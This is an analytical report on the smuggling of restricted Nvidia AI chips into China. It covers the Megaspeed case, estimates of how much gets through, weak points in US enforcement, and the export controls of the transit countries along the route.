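On 9 November 2026, The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia contacted the agents on the case. According to a summary of the report, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents in August 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper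 that Kessler instructed the agents to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules.

Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause and took over the case. Most of this account depends on unnamed officials.

A week later the two departments issued their joint statement, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. They said the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June check. They did not mention Teter's email or a pause, or identify the reports they considered wrong.

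The two accounts agree that the case moved to the Justice Department in 2025, but they suggest different reasons. Commerce stopped after Nvidia's email, but not necessarily because Nvidia wanted it to. If the Justice Department feared that the contact had compromised the case, taking it over may have protected it. The move also didn't spare Megaspeed, since a criminal investigation can lead to prison sentences. A pause could still have helped anyone with something to hide by giving them time to move servers.

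Cotton seems not to have known about any of this. In October 2025 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask for an investigation of Megaspeed, more than nine months after Lutnick's department began one.

### The blacklist and the hearings

Commerce waited until 23 November 2026 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with Apex and five other companies. A US supplier now needs a licence to sell them anything covered by the export rules, and officials will presume they should refuse it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. The stated risk covers "unauthorized end uses or end users", which could include a Chinese-owned customer outside China as well as shipments to China.

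The delay had become a political issue. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen", and three days later President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". By then Nvidia had supposedly sold nothing to Megaspeed for 17 months, so the listing mattered most for other suppliers.

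The Tracker found no public charges or court filings against Megaspeed as of 1 December. The joint statement mentions 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations but announces no charges in this one. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, says that Nvidia has received a subpoena but is not the focus of the investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang.

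Congress began its own inquiries. On 4 November the chairs of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing. House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had previously argued that Nvidia's Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack weighs more than 1.5 tonnes, but freight companies routinely move heavier loads, and one of these racks had just appeared in the Shanghai loan papers. His admission concerned smuggling in general and did not establish that Megaspeed was responsible for any of it.

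Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He also denied in his testimony that he had given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, according to a passage that Senator Ruben Gallego quoted in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

Senators of both parties were unconvinced, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

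## How much of the traffic do the 50 shipments represent?

The 50 shipments are well under 1% of the traffic. Their declared value of $13.4 million would buy about 440 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Both figures are uncertain, but no reasonable assumptions would bring the share close to 1%.

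### From dollars to chips

C4ADS published the total value of the shipments, $13.4 million, but not the number of chips, so estimating that number requires assuming a price. In the university contracts, Chinese institutions paid $1.7 million for 56 restricted chips, or about $30,400 each. At that price, the shipments would contain about 440 chips.

That average may not fit the shipments. The contracts and tenders that C4ADS lists are for products ranging from A100s to gaming cards, and the universities paid Chinese resellers, who add their own profit. The table therefore shows results at other prices. It also converts them into H100-equivalents, since an A100 has just under a third of the computing power of an H100.

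| Assumed price per chip | Where the price comes from | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | A100s in the Florida case | 1,340 | 420 |
| $22,500 | H100s on Lenovo's baseboards | 600 | 600 |
| $30,400 | University purchases, treated as H100s | 440 | 440 |
| $45,000 | Blackwells in Megaspeed's GB300 order | 300 | 700 |
| $50,000 | H100s sold by a broker in China | 270 | 270 |

The first price is the $3.89 million reported in OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, divided by the 400 A100s that allegedly arrived. It is the roughest price because the $3.89 million may also cover other goods. The second price assumes that each of the $180,000 baseboards described by The Wire China carried eight chips. The number of chips varies fivefold across the table, but the computing power varies less than threefold because the cheaper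 chips are slower.

These estimates rely on the declared values, which may be misleading. Senders may understate the value to reduce import tax or make a box look ordinary, and two branches of one company can set almost any price on a transfer between them. If the declared values are too low, the shipments held more chips than the table suggests. They held fewer if the senders declared black-market prices, which Epoch AI thinks could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges.

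All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) provides a limited check from separate records. Its six shipments had a combined value of $642,060 and apparently included the 24 A100s from Etron Vietnam. If so, the average declared price of those A100s was below $26,750, because the total also covers four other shipments. If the C4ADS set consists mainly of A100s, the estimate of 440 chips is probably too low. But even if every sender had declared only a tenth of the true value, the total would still be about 4,400 chips.

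### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, covers chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The researchers estimated the total in two ways, from the chips leaving lawful supply chains and from the black market inside China.

For the first estimate, the researchers listed cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, so they reduced the total by about a fifth and made further allowances for doubt about particular cases. They then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that reporters and investigators have seen a quarter of the traffic.

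The researchers assume that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and that between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips did. A rough calculation uses the midpoints of these ranges, which cuts the list from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 191,000. Removing a fifth leaves about 153,000, and dividing by a quarter gives about 610,000. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range, and got a median of about 530,000.

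The second estimate is based on the number of sellers. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, generally using a range of 204 to 12,000. It also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

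Averaging the two sets of results produced the published median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

### Where the estimate is weak

Nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, and neither has gone to trial. The Megaspeed figure is the less certain of the two. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia located about 86,000 of the company's 136,000 chips in an audit in late 2025. Epoch AI's list counts the other 50,000.

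Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published a count. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If none of the missing chips went to China, the rough estimate above falls from about 610,000 to 430,000, which is still within the published range.

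The estimate depends even more on the detection rate. The same calculation would give about 190,000 H100-equivalents if investigators had seen 80% of the smuggling, and 1.5 million if they had seen 10%. No one knows the real rate. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are reasonable comparisons but not evidence about chip smuggling. It gives the range as 10-80% in the main text but 10-60% in a note.

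The two methods share several cases and rely on many of the same journalists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate. Sellers may also exaggerate how much they can supply. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Other estimates are broadly similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also drew on the CNAS model for its own estimate of the black market.

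Newer reporting suggests the total could be higher. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of the 466,000 individual chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, says it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

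### What the share can and cannot show

If the C4ADS shipments held 440 H100s, they would make up about 0.07% of Epoch AI's median estimate, or one chip in 1,500. The share ranges from 0.02%, using the lowest figure in the table and Epoch AI's highest estimate, to 0.24%, using the highest figure and the lowest estimate. Counting chips instead of computing power, 1,340 cheap A100s would be 0.6% of the 211,000 chips at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The publicly alleged smuggling cases alone involve more than 350 times as many chips as the 440.

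The percentage compares the shipments with smuggling by every route, including direct flights from the United States to Hong Kong. C4ADS may have found a larger share of the chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but nobody has a reliable total for those three countries.

Even one genuine record of an H100 flown from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong would show that somebody had used that route. To measure the traffic, an analyst would also need to know how likely each shipment was to appear in the records. Without knowing this, the analyst can't tell whether the 50 shipments are half of the trade or a thousandth of it. A random sample would help to estimate the share, but C4ADS counted only shipments with openly named chips.

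Comparing C4ADS's list with the one from All Eyes on Wagner could give a rough first estimate of the number of openly labelled shipments. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If most of the six shipments on the All Eyes on Wagner list were also among C4ADS's 50, the total would probably be not much more than 50. If none were, it could be far larger. The estimate would be imperfect because both groups searched similar databases, and it would not cover disguised goods. C4ADS would also have to release the individual entries.

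### The surge in Malaysia's imports

Trade statistics show the whole flow into one transit country, Malaysia. It imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives monthly figures of $1.12 billion for January, $627 million for February, $1.96 billion for March and $2.74 billion for April.

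Both articles rely on a pseudonymous X user's reading of official Taiwanese data, in which the heading for computers covers cheap laptops as well as AI servers, though laptops are unlikely to explain a jump of this size. The published figures for March also differ. TrendForce gives $2.4 billion for computer systems, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion.

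The timing has made people suspicious. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia began to climb in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its chip rules, and GPU imports peaked in April 2025, the month the United States stopped H20 sales to China. If even 1% of the $6.45 billion had gone on to China, it would have been worth nearly five times as much as all the C4ADS shipments.

But Malaysia was also building data centres quickly. Johor, the state next to Singapore, took three years to reach more than 900 megawatts of capacity, compared with 12 to 14 years for Singapore, according to a market analyst in KrASIA's *Malaysia's data center boom*. Malaysia has more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets, according to DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. The investors include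 Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, and *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) puts total investment at more than $34 billion.

Malaysian data centres import much of their equipment, including servers, according to the regional economic monitor AMRO. A building boom would therefore raise imports even if every chip stayed in the country. At $30,000 each, $6.45 billion would buy about 215,000 chips. They would need about 270 megawatts before cooling, well within Johor's capacity, though many of its data centres do other work. Legitimate buyers also had reason to order before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline in May.

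Some of the imports may serve Chinese customers without going to China. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, costing more than $2.5 billion. A few projects on that scale would account for the whole surge.

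The building boom probably explains most of the increase, but it doesn't rule out substantial diversion. Import figures can't distinguish GPUs used in Malaysia from those diverted elsewhere, because they only record what enters the country. Records of GPUs leaving Malaysia, or the electricity use of the data centres that bought them, would be much better evidence.

### A billion dollars in three months

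The *Financial Times* estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, which is the best-known figure for the Chinese end of the trade. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* bases this estimate on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people with direct knowledge of the deals. The Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip.

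Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million worth. By comparison, the C4ADS shipments averaged about $1.1 million per quarter over three years.

Multiplying by four would probably overstate the annual figure, because the estimate covers a period when buyers had just lost lawful access to the H20 and had more reason to turn to smugglers. Adding the estimate to the Supermicro allegations could count some servers twice, since some of those that prosecutors say were diverted that spring may be the ones the newspaper saw for sale.

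The *Financial Times* found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew of them, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. In October 2026 Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the phrase is close to fair for Nvidia's worldwide business but badly misleading for China, where the same chips would make up about a third of the total.

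### Restricted chips in use

In late 2025 The Information, citing six people, reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was training a model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Companies lawfully shipped the chips to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, got the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the machines in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*).

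Technical evidence followed in November 2026. A model's training starts from random numbers, and their pattern can depend on the chip that generates them. Will DePue of Unemployment Labs recovered traces of these starting values from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

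This is strong evidence that the four companies used Blackwells, but not of where the chips were. A developer in Beijing could have rented them in Malaysia. DePue estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, so all 50 shipments together would probably not have been enough for the smallest run.

Other evidence points more directly to hardware inside China. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through systems linked to the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Those chips would fill four servers, but Lava could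 not determine where they were.

The broadest evidence comes from more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) found buyers in these records still acquiring A100s and H100s years after the controls began. The suppliers and buyers formed a network of 374 companies and institutions, including army units, defence universities and shell companies. Like the university contracts, the records identify buyers but not the route the chips took.

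## Why have US agencies stopped so little of it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export controls worldwide with a fairly small staff. Its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to testimony by the bureau's head (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say servers worth more than four times that budget went to China within a few weeks.

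Chips are only part of the unit's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists convictions for sending firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to a sanctioned buyer in Venezuela. Kessler had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was asking Congress for $301 million and 669 positions, but the bureau's presence in Southeast Asia suggests that he wasn't exaggerating much.

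### One officer for eight countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts export control officers to US embassies and consulates, and these officers carry out most end-use checks. The bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven positions, only one of them in Southeast Asia. That officer works in Singapore and also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand, according to the BIS *ECO* page for the post. India has its own officer in New Delhi, and another is posted in Hong Kong, where many of the shipments in the C4ADS findings arrived.

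BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, and Kessler wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later he told Congress that BIS had 25 "enforcement officials" overseas and wanted 65. The 25 may include other kinds of staff or recent hires, and he did not say how many of them work in Southeast Asia.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Its annual report doesn't show how many concerned AI chips. BIS's eleven officers abroad did about 88% of the checks, which is nearly 150 each, or about three a week. At that pace an officer would struggle to test thousands of servers in one warehouse, and counting them isn't enough because some may be replicas, as in the Supermicro case.

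Congress has given BIS more money, but much of it went to other problems. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60% of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, just as the chip controls began. BIS spent that money mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of technology supply chains. GAO also criticised BIS for having no long-term workforce plan.

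BIS also lost specialist knowledge during 2025 as senior career officials left or came under pressure to leave, according to the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. The bureau still relies on computer systems from 2006 and 2008, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would raise the whole bureau's budget from $235 million to $450 million. But new agents will need time to learn how to investigate a smuggling network, and the bureau has fewer veterans to teach them.

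### What officials and sellers cannot see

A licence requirement also means the applicant has to name the buyer to officials before the goods leave. For most of 2023-2025, a sale to a genuine customer in Malaysia or India needed no licence, so BIS received no application and could not check the buyer first. BIS made only 54 of its 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 before a licensing decision. It made the rest after shipment, when the goods could already have been sent elsewhere.

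Officials also can't check a shipment they don't know about. A server that a Taiwanese company flies to Kuala Lumpur never passes through US customs. Nvidia may not know about the sale either, because it often sells through other companies.

Export controls have a better chance of working on chipmaking machines than on chips, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install, while chips are small and factories make them by the million. Even a manufacturer can be wrong about who its customer is. According to the same paper, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets (small pieces of silicon that go into a larger processor) for its AI chips.

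*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a partial remedy. Exporters would report every shipment of high-performance AI chips, and BIS would keep a central register of the current owners abroad. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and ask the owners to produce them. The US Commerce Department apparently had no complete register of this kind in May 2025, because it had to ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

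A register would help only if owners also had to report resales and inspectors came back later, because a smuggler can move a server after an inspection. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled.

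Some members of Congress would prefer chips that report their own location. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, argued in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that companies weren't ready for this and that false alarms would waste investigators' time. He thought tracing chips through paperwork and end-use checks was more realistic. But one officer in Singapore has to do that work for eight countries.

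### What smugglers can earn and what they risk

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says Chinese buyers want Nvidia's restricted chips because they are faster than those available legally, more plentiful, and supported by more mature software. In April 2026 Epoch AI put resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. The premium varies widely between two cases on its list, which covers allegations from 2024 and 2025. About 2,000 chips that cost $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, while 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%.

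The cost of smuggling may be modest. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird estimated how much computing power a Chinese buyer would lose per dollar if smugglers charged only enough to cover their costs. Their central estimate was 20% for a network of shell companies placing small orders and 3% for a few cloud companies acting as fronts and buying in bulk, though both had very wide ranges. A 20% loss is equivalent to a 25% price rise, so a dealer charging one and a half times the manufacturer's price would still make a good profit.

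The enforcement chief of BIS, Peters (2026), told Congress that the agency's maximum fine is too small to deter violators. According to his *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, that maximum is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For arms exports, it is about $1.2 million per violation. The difference matters most for small consignments like those in the C4ADS records, for which twice the average value would be about $536,000.

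The maximum fine can be several times a smuggler's profit. Suppose a smuggler buys one of Lenovo's H100 baseboards for $180,000 and sells it in China for $360,000. The profit is $180,000 before expenses, and the maximum fine is $720,000. If BIS caught one sale in four and collected the full fine each time, smugglers would make nothing on average. If the board sold for only $270,000, catching one sale in six would be enough. Some violators also face up to 20 years in prison.

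These sums suggest that the chance of paying a penalty matters more than its maximum size. China has a long record of smuggling US technology, and CNAS says the smuggling has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. A Hong Kong company with no property in the United States may be able to ignore a fine, and its owner can stay out of reach of American courts.

BIS has become tougher on the companies it can reach. Total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, for exporting chip-design software and hardware. The $252 million settlement with Applied Materials in February 2026, BIS's second-largest stand-alone penalty ever, concerned chipmaking equipment. Both are large American companies with a great deal to lose. Their fines may lead other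 manufacturers to check customers more carefully, but they are unlikely to deter a trader who plans to close his company after three shipments.

### An hour to register a company, years to blacklist one

BIS uses the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, to impose licence requirements on foreign organisations that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. Listing a Hong Kong consignee adds little to the controls on an H100, because any shipment of that chip to Hong Kong already needs a licence. Listing makes more difference for a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore that could otherwise order chips without one.

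Hong Kong's Companies Registry can register a new local company in less than an hour online, or in four working days on paper. The new company still needs a bank account and a supplier willing to deal with it, but a trader who already has contacts could plausibly be trading again within weeks.

Blacklisting has no fixed timetable. BIS can legally add a company without notice or public comment, but in practice officials have to gather evidence and get several departments to agree. Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and listed the company on 23 November 2026, at least 22 months later. The case may not be typical, because Commerce halted its inquiry during that time and the Justice Department took over.

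Politics has slowed the process further. BIS added 142 names to the list in 2025, but by July 2026 it had gone eight months without adding any, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that covers Congress. Critics in both parties took the pause as a sign that the administration was putting trade talks with China ahead of enforcement.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to make shell companies less useful. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to some of their affiliates, so that a listed company couldn't simply buy through a subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule that November in connection with a US-Chinese trade agreement. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. If diplomacy was the reason for both the pause in listings and the suspension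 of this rule, a larger staff would not have prevented either.

Shell companies also have limits. Grunewald and Aird expected them to place small orders with distributors, because a manufacturer would look much harder at an unknown company ordering thousands of chips. The C4ADS shipments, which average about one server each, are consistent with that. Company-1 in the Supermicro case needed warehouses and a plausible business, which take longer to set up than a shell company. BIS asked for a hold on Company-1's shipments in August 2025, and it took effect without any Entity List decision, but prosecutors say that most of the servers had gone by then.

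### Who has to notice the warning signs?

BIS relies on sellers to do much of the checking. Its May 2025 guidance gives warning signs to help them, such as a customer with almost no online presence. The guidance covers anyone who might knowingly help divert chips, including server makers, distributors and freight forwarders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since made part of this a firmer obligation. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A distributor that checks only the name on the share register will probably not have done enough, but the earlier doubts about Megaspeed's real owner show how hard it can be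 to find out who is behind a company.

Checks like these blocked the order for 750 servers in the case against Zheng, Kelly and English. They worked less well at Supermicro, where a co-founder allegedly helped restart paused shipments, and at Lenovo, where Hsu lied about his customer. The checks can therefore stop a careless smuggler who buys from an honest seller, but they can fail if the seller's executives are dishonest or the buyer's documents are false.

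Sellers also have a financial reason to accept questionable customers, because turning one away loses the sale immediately, while the benefit to US security goes to everyone. BIS can change that incentive by fining careless sellers, and the recent penalties may help. In its July 2026 fact sheet, C4ADS wanted the government to go further and enforce stronger verification requirements for intermediaries, where it still saw gaps.

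Smaller companies may need help understanding export controls more than they need the threat of fines. Government training and outreach on the controls have slowed while fines have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). BIS still replied to 35,516 phone calls and emails in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, but a trader in Penang who has never heard of the rules is unlikely to contact it.

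### Does it matter that chips get through?

Nvidia told the *Financial Times* in July 2025 that it provides service and support only for authorised products, and that piecing together data centres from smuggled products makes neither technical nor economic sense. The point about cost is fair, because a company with 1,000 servers will have regular breakdowns and can't send a smuggled board back to the manufacturer under warranty.

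Yet buyers who know all this still pay well above the manufacturer's price, so they evidently expect the chips to be worth the money. A large AI company can hire engineers to maintain its machines and buy spares from the same dealers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, because stricter controls could reduce its lawful sales. Its chief executive accepted in December 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled.

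Enforcement may have made the trade harder since 2025. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations could reduce the flow, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Taking servers apart and rebuilding them in China, as DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly did, also looks expensive. If smuggling had become much harder, the price premium in China should have risen, unless demand fell. Too few prices have been published to show whether it did.

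An earlier forecast is a reason for caution about such hopes. Grunewald and Aird predicted in 2023 that smugglers could get about 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025 if they tried to smuggle on a large scale. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is 280,000, about 50 times as many and well above the top of the 2023 range. Grunewald and Aird had expected smuggling to be harder in practice than it looked from outside.

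A better argument for tolerating some leakage is that export controls can slow down the largest Chinese AI companies without stopping every chip, because those companies need huge numbers of chips in one place and on a predictable schedule. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is comparable to what one American developer, xAI, had at the end of 2025. If dozens of Chinese organisations share those chips, none of them can match xAI with smuggled hardware alone.

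The weakness of this argument is that a skilled developer may not need so many chips. In February 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). One technical estimate is that such a training run needs a few thousand chips at most. Whether the leak is tolerable therefore depends on the aim of the controls. They can still limit China's total computing power if a third of it is smuggled, but they can't reliably keep a few thousand chips from one determined company.

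### Which causes matter most?

One way to rank the causes is by what would have changed the outcome in the known cases. Higher maximum fines probably wouldn't have changed it, since the people accused in the Supermicro case already risked long prison sentences. Adding companies to the Entity List faster would have helped against Megaspeed's other suppliers, but would have done little about small traders who can register a new company. Better guidance would not have stopped the sellers who, according to prosecutors, were part of the scheme.

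Knowing earlier where the servers were would have made a bigger difference. If inspectors had known in 2024 which machines should be in Company-1's warehouses, and had gone to test them, they might have found the first ones missing before the company ordered billions of dollars' worth. Agencies' lack of information about where servers are therefore looks like the most important cause, closely followed by a shortage of inspectors. The price premium comes next, because it keeps attracting new smugglers to replace those who are caught.

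CNAS (2025) similarly criticised US enforcement for punishing violations afterwards instead of looking for the known routes, and said that BIS had too few staff and too little money to keep up alone. This ranking relies heavily on cases that investigators discovered, and the smugglers they missed may have succeeded for other reasons. But it suggests how a bigger budget should be spent. With 65 officials abroad instead of 25, BIS could visit many more warehouses, but someone would have to tell the officials which serial numbers they should find there.

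## What have the governments along the route done?

US export officers need local authorities to seize a server in Kuala Lumpur or make a trader in Hong Kong answer questions, and those authorities usually need a local offence to act on. Malaysia created such an offence for AI chips in July 2025. Singapore has charged five people and six companies with offences such as fraud and money laundering, not with breaking export controls.

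The table covers only local law as of early December 2026, because the US licence requirement for shipments to China applies regardless of the transit country's rules.

| Place | Is it a local offence to send the chips on to China? | Who checks? | Has anyone been punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes, without a permit, since July 2025, though the rule's wording leaves a gap | Trade ministry and customs | No known convictions; reviews under way |
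| Singapore | Only if the goods are on its own control list, have a weapons link, or someone lies about them | Customs and police | Five people and six companies charged; no known convictions |
| Vietnam | Possibly, since October 2025, depending on the goods | Trade ministry and customs | No known cases |
| India | Yes, without a licence, for goods on its dual-use list | Foreign trade directorate and customs | No known cases over chips for China |
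| Thailand | Mainly if there is a link to weapons of mass destruction | Foreign trade department and customs | No known cases |
| Hong Kong | Only for goods on its own list, without a Hong Kong licence | Trade and Industry Department and customs | No known cases |

### What the local control lists cover

Most of these places had export controls long before AI chips became a concern. Many of their control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. Singapore takes its list from Wassenaar and the European Union, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025).

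These lists cover very powerful computers but measure their power in a way that suits older concerns. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department lists computers above 70 "weighted teraflops". This measure counts calculations on the high-precision 64-bit numbers that scientists use in physical simulations, and multiplies the total by 0.3 for most processors. An H100 does about 34 trillion such calculations per second, so a server with eight H100s scores roughly 82, which is over the limit. Eight A100s score only about 23, and a single H100 card about 10.

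By this rough calculation, a trader would need a Hong Kong licence for a complete H100 server but not for an A100 server or a box of single cards. US rules also count the less precise calculations common in AI, so they restrict all three. A trader with a listed server needs a permit that local officials can grant or refuse, but the lists don't make it an offence to lack a US licence.

### Malaysia's permit rule

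In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to track shipments of high-end Nvidia chips, so that servers bound for Malaysian data centres would stay there. On 14 July, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance US AI chips would need a permit. The MITI statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), describes the permit requirement as a way to close gaps while officials considered adding the chips to the main control list.

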